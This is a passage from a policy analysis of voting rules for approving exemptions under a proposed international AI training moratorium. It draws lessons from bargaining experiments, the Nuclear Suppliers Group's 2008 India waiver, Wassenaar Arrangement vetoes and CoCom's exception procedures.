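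### What does it cost to buy the last vote?

Buchanan and Tullock expected unanimity to make people bargain harder, which is a separate effect from agreement being less likely because more people must consent. Unanimity might instead make people more willing to accept a poor offer, since refusing would wreck the deal for everybody.

Miller and Vanberg tested this with 48 Oxford students, in groups of three dividing £20. In each round the students proposed divisions and voted on them, and a computer randomly chose which proposal counted. If that proposal failed, the money shrank by 10% and another round began. For half the students, a proposal needed two votes to pass, and for the other half it needed all three. They played 15 times for money, with new partners each time.

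In the first round, 87% of proposals passed under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. The difference is barely statistically significant, and the test probably overstates the certainty because it counts repeated results from the same students as independent. When an offer was worth about as much to a student as continuing to play would be in theory, individual students rejected it 64% of the time under unanimity and 48% under majority rule. Rejection rates for more generous offers did not differ between the two rules.

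Miller and Vanberg think students accepted more readily under majority rule because they feared exclusion. That fear was reasonable, since more than three quarters of majority-rule proposals in the last ten periods gave one person nothing. Under unanimity, students' power to delay a deal also protected them from a very bad one, and almost every proposal gave everyone at least 30%.

The experiment's subjects were students dividing cash, not governments assessing a training run, and they could not talk, link one issue to another or look for outside allies. The results are still relevant to requests where the technical question is settled and a state is withholding consent to get something else, but much less relevant when a state objects because it thinks the model is dangerous.

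Later experiments mostly support the finding. In *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2014) found that unanimity caused more delay than majority rule in both small and large groups, and that proposals failed more often in larger groups under either rule. But the extra delay from unanimity was no greater in large groups than in small ones, contrary to what Buchanan and Tullock expected. In *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, every second of discussion raised the risk that the game would end without a deal, yet groups that needed unanimity still talked longer.

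*Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* describes a 2002 result by Eraslan and Merlo that majorities can agree too soon when the sum to be divided is likely to grow. Members of today's majority may prefer a guaranteed share now to the risk of exclusion later. Similarly, seven states might approve a training run this year to benefit their own developers, even if a much better safety test were a year away.

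Outside the laboratory, political scientists have compared the output of 30 international organisations from 1980 to 2011. They counted the decisions of each organisation's main intergovernmental body and compared them with that body's own past output, because the European Union passes hundreds of decisions a year and the International Whaling Commission about a dozen. They also used each organisation's formal rules to score how far its members had given up their vetoes. Moving from the lower quartile of that score (0.12) to the upper quartile (0.37) was associated with a rise of 0.14 in the index of long-run output. For the Lisbon Treaty's extension of majority voting in the EU in 2009, the statistical model predicted a rise of 0.05. The actual rise from 2010 to 2011 was 0.04, or about 120 decisions.

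The effect is modest and not very robust. Majority voting had no clear effect of its own on short-run output, and the long-run effect lost statistical significance in some alternative analyses. More importantly for exemptions, the index counts decisions regardless of their quality, so a committee that approved every request without reading it would score extremely well.

### Will the outvoted comply?

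In the models discussed so far, states carry out whatever the group decides. Maggi and Morelli drop that assumption in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2003; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2006). No court or police force can make a sovereign state obey a vote it lost, so the state will comply only if it expects to gain more from future cooperation than from defecting now.

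In one model, a joint action benefits every member by B, but only if all members take part. Each supporter gives up less than B to take part, and each opponent gives up more. Members don't know in advance whether they will be supporters or opponents on a given issue. If someone could enforce the result, some form of majority rule would usually be best, since a large gain to many outweighs a loss to a few.

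Suppose again that there are ten states, and that an action gives each state a benefit of 1 but costs each supporter 0.5 and each opponent 2. With seven supporters, the supporters gain a total of 3.5 and the three opponents lose 3, so the action is worthwhile. With six supporters, the gain is 3 and the loss is 4, so it isn't. The best rule therefore requires seven votes out of ten, but under it each outvoted state must accept a loss of 1 today.

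The state will accept the loss if δ/(1 − δ) times the average gain per decision is at least 1. The discount factor δ is the value a government places on the next decision relative to the current one. If each state has an 80% chance of supporting an action, the average gain is about 0.22, and δ must be at least 0.82. Below that, states won't keep to the seven-of-ten rule, and unanimity is the best rule they will keep to. Unanimity needs no enforcement because no state ever has to act against its own interest, but it yields only about a quarter of the average gain, since most worthwhile actions fail.

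The discount factor depends on how patient governments are, how long they expect to stay in power, and how often the group meets. A government that discounts the future by 10% a year has a factor of 0.97 between decisions three months apart, and 0.73 between decisions three years apart. A body that handled exemptions every quarter could therefore sustain a majority rule that would break down in a body meeting every few years.

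Maggi and Morelli also find that, in their model, a threshold between the best majority rule and unanimity has no advantage. A state that would defy a seven-to-three vote would also defy a nine-to-one vote, because its own loss is the same. On this view, raising a threshold from two thirds to nine tenths to reassure reluctant states blocks sound decisions without reducing the incentive to defy those that pass. For a middle range of discount factors, it is better to separate issues by their stakes, with majority rule for low-stakes issues and unanimity for high-stakes ones, roughly as the EU does with technical regulation and foreign policy.

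States that find a majority decision intolerable can also leave the agreement. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* reports that vetoes and exit clauses tend to substitute for each other in these organisations' founding treaties. A moratorium with majority voting would probably face more pressure for an easy exit clause, and it could end if one leading AI power left.

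Majority approval is easier for an exemption than for Maggi and Morelli's joint action because an exemption doesn't need every state to take part. If seven of ten states approve a German medical model, the other three only have to leave it alone. They could still retaliate by withholding chips or training a large model of their own, but a small state with neither chips nor developers could do little to defy the decision. Compliance is a serious problem mainly when the outvoted state is powerful, which is a better argument for giving vetoes to the United States and China than for giving them to everyone.

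The argument reverses when a request is refused. In the model, keeping the status quo requires no action from anyone, so a veto is always self-enforcing. Under a moratorium, a state whose request fails must continue to refrain from the training it wanted to do. If one government vetoes an exemption that the other nine want, the treaty depends on restraint by those nine. An applicant with more at stake is more tempted to train anyway, and unanimity does nothing to reduce that temptation. When a broad majority refuses a request, at least more governments are willing to enforce the refusal.

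## Has consensus in the Nuclear Suppliers Group blocked exemptions?

The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus which conditions a country must meet to buy reactors and nuclear fuel. In September 2008 it exempted India from the most important one. Any one of the 45 members could have vetoed the exemption. At least six had serious objections, but none vetoed it.

Seven governments began meeting in London in 1975, a year after India exploded a nuclear device. India had made the plutonium in a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes, using heavy water from the United States, as Hibbs recounts in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (2024). The group they formed, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, now has 48 members, which agree on guidelines for nuclear exports and apply them through their own licensing laws. The group says in *Communication Received from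 the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026) that the guidelines are not legally binding and that it takes no collective decisions on individual licences. The communication was published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities to check that nobody diverts material to weapons.

These inspections and the related monitoring, known as safeguards, are the group's main condition. Under the group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), members should sell reactors, fuel and other listed items to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if it accepts safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. The group adopted this rule, called full-scope safeguards, in 1992. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that tested before 1967, so India counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state despite its weapons.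 India has never joined the treaty and would not open its whole programme to inspectors, so the 1992 rule shut it out of most nuclear trade.

The rule has two exceptions, and neither requires a vote. An exporter may supply such a state when the delivery is essential to the safe operation of an existing facility, and contracts that predate the rule may continue. Changing the guidelines requires "unanimous consent", although the group otherwise describes its method as consensus. Between meetings, it can approve some proposals by silence. A government that wants to sell to a country like India can therefore try to persuade every other member to change the rule, or decide that an exception already covers the sale.

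### The waiver of 2008

The United States had pushed for the 1992 rule, but it now tried to persuade the other members to waive it for India. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed to work towards civilian nuclear trade. India would put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards, but not the other eight. On 6 August 2008 the United States sent the group a draft waiver with no conditions, because India insisted on a "clean" exemption.

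The group met in Vienna on 21 and 22 August. Members reportedly proposed more than 50 amendments on the first day, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal Reaches NSG Brink*. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland raised the most serious objections, and Canada and Japan reportedly supported some changes. WILPF, a peace organisation that opposed the waiver, said that almost half the member governments proposed amendments.

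The objectors wanted trade to end if India tested another weapon. They also wanted to ban sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce material for bombs as well as reactor fuel. Other proposals would have required India to give the IAEA wider inspection powers or to undergo periodic reviews of its eligibility. The meeting ended without a decision.

The group reconvened on 4 September with a revised American draft. Two days earlier, a committee chairman in the US Congress had published the State Department's answers to questions about America's own policy on trade with India. *Thirty words that saved the day* (Varadarajan, 2008) reports that New Zealand and Ireland asked why the group should settle for anything less strict than that policy. But by the end of the day only seven countries were still opposed, according to *NSG Waiver for India* (Srivastava, 2008).

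On 5 September India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, issued a statement reaffirming the country's moratorium on nuclear tests and its other non-proliferation policies. Germany, which chaired the group, had suggested a statement of this kind. A European diplomat called the statement's circulation the turning point, although it mostly repeated existing positions. Six governments still wanted binding conditions. Russia and France, like India, opposed automatic termination, because they did not want a committee to force such a decision on them.

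India accepted a final text shortly before 11.30 that night. At two in the morning, Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and China were still undecided. China had stated no specific objection but said it needed clearance from Beijing. American and Indian officials lobbied the four through the night, and Bush reportedly telephoned China's president, Hu Jintao. By the time the full meeting resumed at eleven, all four had agreed, and the group adopted the waiver that day, 6 September. A diplomat from one of the reluctant European countries said his government and several others had been "leaned on at the highest levels", as Varadarajan reports in *NSG waiver enables member states to provide India full civil nuclear cooperation*.

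Accounts of the last hours differ. An Indian official told Varadarajan that China gave way first and New Zealand last, but Srivastava says New Zealand accepted earlier and the Chinese delegation stayed away on the final day. Kimball (2008), of the Arms Control Association, lists China among the countries that made statements that day, which seems inconsistent with Srivastava's account. Under consensus, China's absence would not have blocked the waiver.

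The same Indian official said the four were a problem as long as they stayed together, but nobody objected because none of them wanted to be "the last man standing". Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. Any one veto would have protected all the reluctant governments, so each had reason to hope that another would cast it and face American anger.

A waiver can be more likely to pass when six governments oppose it than when one does, because each may leave the veto to another. Suppose that the harm a government suffers from vetoing is half as large as its benefit from stopping the waiver. A lone objector would veto. If six such governments decide independently, each is indifferent between vetoing and staying silent when there is a 50% chance that the other five all stay silent. In equilibrium, each vetoes with probability 1 − 0.5^(1/5), or about 13%, and there is a 44% chance that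 none does. These figures are invented, and real diplomats can coordinate, so anyone seeking their consent has a good reason to approach them separately.

### What the objectors got

The objectors mainly wanted supplies to end automatically if India conducted a nuclear test, but they got only a weaker link between India's promises and the group's decision. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) lists India's commitments, including its test moratorium. The operative part is "based on" those commitments, as India had reaffirmed them on 5 September.

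Argentina and Brazil then had the link loosened with the words "without prejudice to national positions thereon". They wanted to protect their own access to enrichment technology and had no particular dispute with India. Because the group decided by consensus, they had as much leverage over the wording as the governments that wanted it stricter.

The objectors also strengthened the clause on consultations. The group must now meet if any member believes that circumstances require consultations, and members may raise all aspects of how the waiver works. One government can therefore force a discussion but not a decision. On enrichment and reprocessing, the waiver only referred to existing guidelines that urged members to show restraint in selling the technology to anyone. Another change replaced "partnership with India" with "cooperation with India", which can't have had much practical effect.

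Carnegie Endowment (2008) dismissed the final changes as "a dozen superficial" ones. This slightly understates the importance of the duty to meet but fairly describes most of the other changes.

Several governments used national statements to make points they had failed to get into the text. New Zealand expected the exemption to become "null and void" if India tested, and Japan said that the logical consequence of a test would be to end trade. Ireland recorded its understanding that no member currently intended to sell India enrichment or reprocessing technology. Germany expected India to take further steps, including ending production of material for weapons.

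One diplomat said his country had joined the consensus mainly because of private assurances on enrichment technology and on India's compliance. The chair issued no separate statement setting out these assurances, but the national statements went into the group's internal records and could embarrass a government that later ignored them. The statements don't amend the waiver, and saying that nobody "currently intends" to sell something doesn't rule out a later decision to sell it.

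### Who could end the waiver?

If India tested a nuclear weapon, any member could call a meeting. Under the guidelines, the members should then agree on a response, which could include ending nuclear trade with India. But the group works by consensus, so a single state could block a cut-off, as the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* pointed out at the time. Hibbs considers the risk that the exemption would be revoked minimal for the same reason.

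Disagreement among the members kept India out of most nuclear trade until September 2008, when the group agreed to a waiver. Withdrawing the waiver would also take consensus, so disagreement now keeps it in force. Drafters can avoid this by designing exemptions to end without a consensus decision, such as on a fixed date.

Members can still refuse to sell to India on their own, because the waiver permits sales without requiring them. American law requires the United States to stop trading after an Indian nuclear test unless the president intervenes, and Kimball expected most other suppliers to do the same. But India might need only one willing supplier, and it also planned a fuel reserve large enough to run its reactors for their lifetimes if imports stopped. A boycott by individual states could be even weaker under an AI moratorium, because a developer that already has its chips needs no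 further deliveries to finish an exempted training run.

The group later narrowed the waiver in one respect. In June 2011 it agreed that members should not sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to any country that does not meet a list of criteria, the first of which is NPT membership. The Hindu (2011) argued that the group had aimed this criterion at India, since the full-scope rule already excluded the other countries outside the treaty. The waiver made sales of this technology to India subject to paragraphs 6 and 7 of the guidelines, so when the group rewrote paragraph 6 to include the new restriction, it applied to India as well.

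Indian officials objected that the new rule undid part of the 2008 bargain, but India wasn't a member, so it had no veto. The United States supported the rule and maintained that it took nothing away from the waiver. In 2008, the expectation of such a rule had helped American diplomats persuade other governments not to demand a ban in the waiver itself.

The objectors thus got part of what they wanted three years late. Consensus also caused this delay, since the members had debated the rules for seven years before agreeing, as the World Politics Review's *NSG's India Waiver Highlights Flawed U.S. Approach* recounts. From 2008 to 2011, India was therefore legally eligible for sensitive technology, and only a request for restraint and some diplomatic assurances stood in the way.

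### Tarapur and Chashma

Other exporters didn't ask for a waiver. In August 2000 Russia agreed to supply uranium fuel for two American-built reactors at Tarapur in western India. The reactors were under safeguards, but much of India's nuclear programme was not. Russia invoked the exception for safe operation. According to a State Department statement, *U.S. Deeply Regrets Russian Shipment of Uranium Fuel to India* (Reeker, 2001), the "overwhelming majority" of the group's 39 members expressed strong concerns at a meeting that December. Russia had shipped the fuel anyway by February 2001.

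The group had no effective way to stop Russia. The guidelines allow these deliveries "when they are deemed essential" for safety, without specifying who decides. Each government issues its own export licences, so Russia decided for itself whether the exception applied. It had to inform the other members and consult them if appropriate, but it didn't need their approval. The group would presumably have needed Russia's agreement to decide formally that Russia had misread the exception.

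When Russia later arranged to supply more fuel, a questioner asked an Indian official whether the group had approved. In a briefing published by the Indian Embassy in the US, the official replied that Russia had notified the group and cited the safety clause, and that a fuel shortage would have affected the plant's reliable and safe operation. The safety argument is strained, since operators can shut down a reactor that is running out of fuel. Avoiding a loss of electricity is a much better reason to supply the fuel.

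Russia used the exception for older contracts as well. In 1988 the Soviet Union agreed to build two large reactors at Kudankulam in southern India, and Russia claimed that the deal predated the 1992 rule. The Arms Control Association reported that American officials disagreed because the two sides had reached an understanding but had not signed a formal agreement or exchanged any money.

China has relied on the same exception to build reactors for Pakistan, including those at Chashma in Punjab. Pakistan, like India, has nuclear weapons and is outside the NPT, but it has never received a waiver. Hibbs reports that China claims to have concluded all the supply agreements before 1992, and that it has continued to export power plants over the objections of many members. The guidelines allow even later agreements, because for states that joined late the rule covers only agreements made after they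 joined, which China did in 2004. A broad enough agreement from before then might cover reactors that nobody had yet designed, and outsiders cannot easily check what it contains.

Pakistan has therefore obtained power reactors without an exemption. India spent three years getting one, then planned twelve plants with American and French companies. As of late 2024 none had materialised, mainly because of disagreements over liability for accidents. India did gain access to fuel. It has nuclear cooperation agreements with at least ten of the group's supplier states, and *Can Australian uranium fuel India’s nuclear future without sparking arms race?* (Mukherji, 2026) reports a new deal for Australian uranium.

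A treaty on AI training could easily have similar gaps. It might exempt runs that are essential for safety, or runs that developers had already begun when it took effect. If each government decides for itself whether a run qualifies, a strict voting rule gives it a reason to interpret these clauses broadly and avoid the vote. The treaty would need to have someone other than that government decide whether a run qualifies, and to define what counts as having begun.

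### India's bid to join

In 2016 India applied for membership. Pakistan applied too, with China's encouragement. The United States again pressed reluctant governments, but the group's meeting in Seoul that June ended without agreement. China argued that new members had to belong to the NPT. Indian officials blamed one country, while a Chinese official insisted that others shared China's doubts, according to The Wire's *India Stumbles at NSG Door, Blames One Country for Tripping It Up*. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, New Zealand and Turkey did also oppose admitting India at that time, The Daily Signal reported.

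The group's 2001 membership guidance lists compliance with the NPT as one factor among others. It therefore allows for members outside the treaty, as France was when it helped to found the group. Rafael Grossi, a former chair, worked with American officials on criteria that could apply to every candidate. One government objected on procedural grounds, and others thought the proposal favoured India over Pakistan.

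India was still waiting for membership in 2026. A joint statement during Prime Minister Narendra Modi's visit to Slovakia that year affirmed Slovakia's "constructive approach" to India's bid (India Gazette, *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*). CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence research centre, lists the consensus rule and persistent opposition from China and some European states among the obstacles. The group's chair did not mention any decision on new members when reporting on its work to an NPT conference in May (Tropepi, *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, 2026).

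The members have better reasons for caution about admitting India than they had about the waiver, even if the delay looks like paralysis. A new member gets a veto, which India could use to keep Pakistan out or to stop the group from withdrawing India's waiver after a nuclear test. The members could agree in advance that India would not vote on Pakistan's application, though Hibbs thinks this would compromise the consensus rule. The delay also does India fairly little harm, because the waiver already gives it access to foreign fuel and equipment for its safeguarded plants.

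Despite the deadlock, consensus seems to work tolerably well in the group when a decision doesn't concern a member's ally or rival. In 2022 and 2023, with Russia's war in Ukraine dividing the members, they could not even agree on a public statement after their annual meetings, as Brockmann and Héau describe in *The multilateral export control regimes*. Yet in 2023 they agreed on technical changes to the lists of controlled goods, including new controls on equipment for producing heavy water. In 2025 they adjusted the temperature range for a type of turbine, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) reports.

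### Did the veto improve the decision?

If Srivastava's count is right, 38 of the 45 members were willing to accept the revised draft by the end of 4 September 2008. The waiver could therefore have passed that evening under a two-thirds rule, which required 30 votes, or a three-quarters rule, which required 34. On this rough comparison, the veto's direct effect was whatever changed over the next two days, chiefly the reference to India's statement and the duty to hold a meeting.

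The effect of the consensus rule at the August meeting is harder to judge. If almost half the members wanted amendments, the first American draft might also have failed under a two-thirds rule.

Members scrutinised the waiver, asking about important issues such as future tests, inspections and the technology India might acquire. But they approved it before India had formally declared which facilities it would open to inspectors. India had circulated a non-binding list, but had still not filed the declaration by 18 September. During the final night, the last objectors received telephone calls but no important new evidence.

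Whether the states that gave in were wrong to do so depends on how the arrangement affected non-proliferation, which is disputed and can't be determined from the voting record. Srivastava thought it a net gain because it would bring most of India's reactors under permanent safeguards. Kimball called it a "nonproliferation disaster", arguing that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for bombs. According to critics within the group, whose views the Carnegie Endowment (2016) summarises, some members supported the arrangement for strategic reasons that had little to do with non-proliferation.

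The strongest member does not always prevail under consensus. The United States wanted India admitted to the group in 2016 and failed. In 2008 China had been unwilling to block India by itself, but by 2016 it was prepared to take most of the blame for doing so, and American pressure on smaller governments could not overcome its opposition. *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2017) traces how rivalries among the United States, Russia and China entered the group's deliberations, largely because of India, after two decades in which the group had avoided them.

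Every member had the same formal veto in both years, but New Zealand's won only a few changes in wording and some delay, while China's has kept India out of the group for a decade. If thirty states had to reach consensus on an exemption for a large training run, the smaller states' vetoes might count for little whenever the United States and China both wanted the run to go ahead. The rule would then work much like the MIRI draft, except that the other 28 states would share responsibility for the result.

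## What has the veto done in the Wassenaar Arrangement and its predecessor?

The Wassenaar Arrangement covers trade in weapons and dual-use goods, which are civilian products with military uses, such as lasers and advanced chips. Like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it makes decisions by consensus. Its 42 members include the United States, Russia, India, Ukraine and every EU state except Cyprus. They maintain shared lists of goods whose export each member should control. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, notes that the lists are politically rather than legally binding.

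Each member government issues its own export licences, so the members never decide on exemptions together. If a Japanese firm wants to sell a listed machine abroad, Japan decides. A Wassenaar veto usually stops a new restriction, so the nearest equivalent under an AI moratorium would be a veto on lowering the cap.

Wassenaar's predecessor, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), is a closer precedent for exemptions. The United States and its allies used it from 1949 to 1994 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc, and a member that wanted to sell embargoed goods there needed every other member's consent. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* describes how CoCom's 17 members negotiated a replacement after the Cold War and reached agreement in December 1995. Russia, once a target of the embargo, joined the new group and gained a veto.

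### What Russia has blocked

Since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russia has vetoed several proposed additions to the Wassenaar lists, including controls on semiconductors, quantum computers and industrial 3D printing. According to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, published in 2024 by CSIS, a Washington research institute, Russia values its membership for the international status and the power to block proposals that would harm its interests.

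Russia causes some of the delay, and so does the meeting schedule. CSIS reports that a new technology can take up to three years to reach the list, partly because the members hold only one plenary meeting a year, and three years is a long time in chipmaking.

Members have still agreed on less contentious changes. In 2025 they updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment and ceramic composites, among others. They also removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The European Commission blamed Russia's behaviour for the small number of changes to export-control groups' lists in 2024 (*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821*, 2025). The veto has blocked agreement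 on the most contested technologies but not on routine updates, much as in the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Russia has also kept Montenegro out, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control*, which reports that Serbia is also waiting to join. China applied in the 2000s, but members worried about its record on proliferation and its interest faded. At the end of 2025 the chair reported only that members had reviewed the progress of current applications. The next plenary was due in December 2026.

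### How other members went round the veto

Consensus limits what goes on the shared list, but a member can always control more goods than the list requires. In 2024 many members did so in parallel. France imposed national controls on quantum computing and advanced semiconductors in February, and Britain, Canada, Japan and others followed over the next eight months. That September the United States gave them an incentive by letting 24 technologies be exported without an individual licence to countries with equivalent controls. CSIS counted eleven countries that qualified for at least some of the technologies.

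EU law lets the Commission update the common list of export controls only to match commitments that member states have accepted in the international groups or in treaties. The Commission maintains that it cannot adopt uniform controls independently of those groups, except on surveillance technology. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", although the arrangement had not adopted them. The Commission treated this as sufficient and added the items to the EU list on 8 September.

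The EU's update to its export controls on dual-use technologies took effect in mid-November 2025. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* cites a *Financial Times* report that this was the first time since the invasion of Ukraine that the Commission had acted without international consensus. The EU still relied on all 27 of its governments agreeing, but no longer needed Russia's agreement.

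The workaround soon became routine. In its July 2026 *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), the Commission asked for five more years of the power it had used. That September it announced another update to the control list, which again combined changes agreed in the international groups with extra commitments by EU members. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) lists advanced computing chips and equipment for inspecting the masks used in chipmaking among the additions. The new list took effect on 20 November 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026).

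Britain took a similar approach. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) proposed adopting the changes agreed in the export-control groups in 2025 and, separately, tightening controls on chipmaking equipment and advanced computing. Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026) reports that the government laid the regulations before Parliament on 3 November and that they were due to take effect on 1 December.

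This has made the controls less uniform. Seven EU countries have national lists of emerging technologies, and their controls may differ in wording, legal form and coverage, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. More than half of EU members have some controls beyond the common list. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) describes the Commission's worry about "forum shopping", in which goods move freely from a member state that controls them to one that does not, and then leave the EU from there.

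The 2025 update reduced this problem but didn't end it. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that the Commission was still publishing a compilation of separate national lists in July 2026. Other EU members can choose whether to require licences for the items on these lists.

States could get round a veto on lowering an AI training cap in the same way, by adopting a lower cap at home, without breaking any promise to other states. They would probably have the same trouble with uniformity, since a developer could move its training run to a state that kept the higher cap. This route does not help a state that wants an exemption, because permitting a forbidden training run would break the moratorium.

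### Why not leave Russia out?

The parallel controls led to proposals for a "Wassenaar minus one", in which the other members would expel Russia or cooperate without it. American and EU officials discussed the idea in January 2024. Its supporters could reasonably argue that a state at war with another member should not decide which technologies the rest control together, and that one common list would serve exporters better than a dozen national ones. VDMA, an association of more than 3,600 engineering companies, wanted members to implement the proposals they had discussed even if Russia vetoed them.

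Expelling Russia is close to impossible under the existing rules, because the arrangement has no expulsion procedure and all 42 members, including Russia, would have to agree. An attempt could also alienate other members and leave what CSIS calls a "minus several" group.

A new organisation would avoid Russia's veto but might lose part of the current membership, which includes India and Turkey. Many countries refer to the Wassenaar lists in their own laws, and non-members such as Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have adopted similar controls. European governments also worry that China would see a new group as directed against it.

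Another argument for keeping the arrangement is that its technical work continues even when a proposal fails. SIPRI points out that members discussed controls on quantum computers and semiconductors at Wassenaar before adopting them separately. Alternatives to the export-control groups have attracted little support. A group without Russia would presumably also need American leadership, but in March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings.

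These objections seem strong enough to explain why Russia was still a member at the end of 2025. Parallel controls had already given the other members much of what they wanted, and a new group would not by itself make them agree on every item. The drafters of a moratorium could at least decide in advance when a state loses its vote, because the state concerned will not consent to such a rule once a dispute has begun.

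### How CoCom decided on exceptions

CoCom was not based on a treaty and worked largely in secret. Seven governments started it, and by 1953 it had fifteen members: the United States, Canada, Japan and twelve European allies. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, described CoCom's workings in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979). Members embargoed weapons, nuclear materials and a long list of industrial goods. Most disputes concerned industrial goods with possible military uses, especially computers.

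Suppose that in 1977 a West German company wanted to sell an embargoed computer to a factory in Poland. It would first apply to its own government, which could reject the sale or send a request to CoCom's headquarters in Paris, where representatives met weekly to consider exceptions.

The other fourteen governments then reviewed the request. In Washington, officials from five departments, advised by the CIA, examined the computer's technical specifications, the proposed use and buyer, and whether Poland could get a similar machine elsewhere. If the officials disagreed, they passed the case to more senior officials and, if necessary, to a still higher level.

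The members were supposed to decide within 18 days. If they didn't, the case automatically came up again two weeks later, after which West Germany could extend the period a week at a time. All fifteen governments had to agree, and a request did not pass merely because time had run out. Approval covered only the sale in question, and members could approve part of a request and refuse the rest.

By the mid-1980s, computing power helped determine which machines needed this full review. *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports* describes a mainframe threshold, a "processing data rate" of 48 million, above which a sale to the Soviet bloc needed a general exception. Defense Department officials treated the threshold as an effective ban, while Commerce officials said it only triggered closer scrutiny. States could have much the same argument about a training cap with exemptions.

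### Did unanimity mean refusal, delay or approval?

The record for 1974 to 1977 shows far more approvals than the voting rule might suggest.

| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 |

CoCom refused between 1% and 4% of the requests it decided each year, so at least 96% passed. If each of its fourteen reviewing governments had mistakenly objected to 5% of sound requests, as each state did in the earlier example of ten states, only about half of the sound requests would have passed.

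In 1976 members approved 84% of requests, but these made up only 36% of the total value, or $162 million out of $446 million. Governments withdrew 36 requests that year, worth $187 million. Some of these were probably refusals in effect, since a government that expects an objection may prefer to withdraw. In 1977 approved requests made up 68% of the total value. The share of requests approved is therefore a poor guide to what happened to the biggest sales, though one or two very large cases could have distorted the 1976 figures.

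The United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases that CoCom formally refused in 1977. It was also the largest applicant, with about four in ten of all requests. In 1976 CoCom approved 95% of American requests and 75% of other members' requests. The OTA's counts show no refused American request in 1976 or 1977, although its dollar figures suggest one refusal in 1977, worth about $30,000.

Other members could have retaliated against American requests but apparently chose not to. The simplest explanation is that they generally wanted more trade with the East and had no reason to object. A veto gives the most influence to the member with the strictest view, which in CoCom was usually the United States.

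The United States caused much of the delay as well. CoCom approval added an average of 40 days to most American export cases, according to a presidential task force. GAO's audit report *Export Controls* (1979) examined 76 requests submitted to the United States in 1977 and found that the United States withheld its opinion more often and for longer than other members did. Its delegation in Paris often couldn't explain why, and some American officials didn't know about the deadlines. The report also says that the slow decisions disturbed other CoCom governments. The share of requests still pending rose from 8% in 1974 to 16% in 1977.

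CoCom thus usually approved requests, often after a delay, and its occasional refusals nearly always involved the United States. It is harder to tell whether members were rubber-stamping requests. In 1977 they had an average of more than twenty for each weekly meeting, so they can't have discussed many of them at length in Paris. Washington's own review was elaborate and may have been thorough, but other governments had fewer resources.

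The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, studied the system again in *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987). They found that smaller governments often lacked technical experts and sought advice from companies that might compete with the applicant. The governments removed confidential details first, but other members still suspected them of passing on commercial intelligence. A moratorium that relied on the AI industry to help states review training runs would invite the same suspicion.

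Members also suspected each other of objecting for commercial reasons. French officials told the OTA that a country might block a rival's sale until it had developed the same product itself. The National Academies' panel looked for evidence that the United States used the exceptions process to gain an unfair advantage and found none. This suggests that slow and strict American reviews were not simply a way to help American firms, though it doesn't rule out commercial motives among other members.

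### When policy changed

The same committee could be much stricter when its members changed their policy. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States persuaded its allies to allow no exceptions for embargoed exports to the Soviet Union, though exports to Eastern European countries could still receive them. The United States could probably have blocked the Soviet exceptions alone by objecting to every request, but the agreed policy made that unnecessary.

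CoCom treated China more leniently. In 1985 it agreed to speed up requests for exports to China, and it let members approve certain equipment in 27 categories without consulting the others. The voting rule alone can't explain why, by then, a computer that members would not sell to the Soviet Union might still go to Poland with unanimous consent, or to China on one government's decision.

CoCom also varied its procedure by the sensitivity of the goods. The National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* (1987) describes several levels:

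- The most sensitive goods needed unanimous approval, and members had eight weeks to ask questions.
- For some less sensitive goods, members agreed to look favourably on requests that met conditions set in advance.
- For certain products, members decided within 45 days whether to approve a whole category, after which individual sales needed less review or none.
- A government could approve some exports itself if it notified the others 30 days before shipment.
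- For the least sensitive goods on the list, it only had to report monthly statistics.

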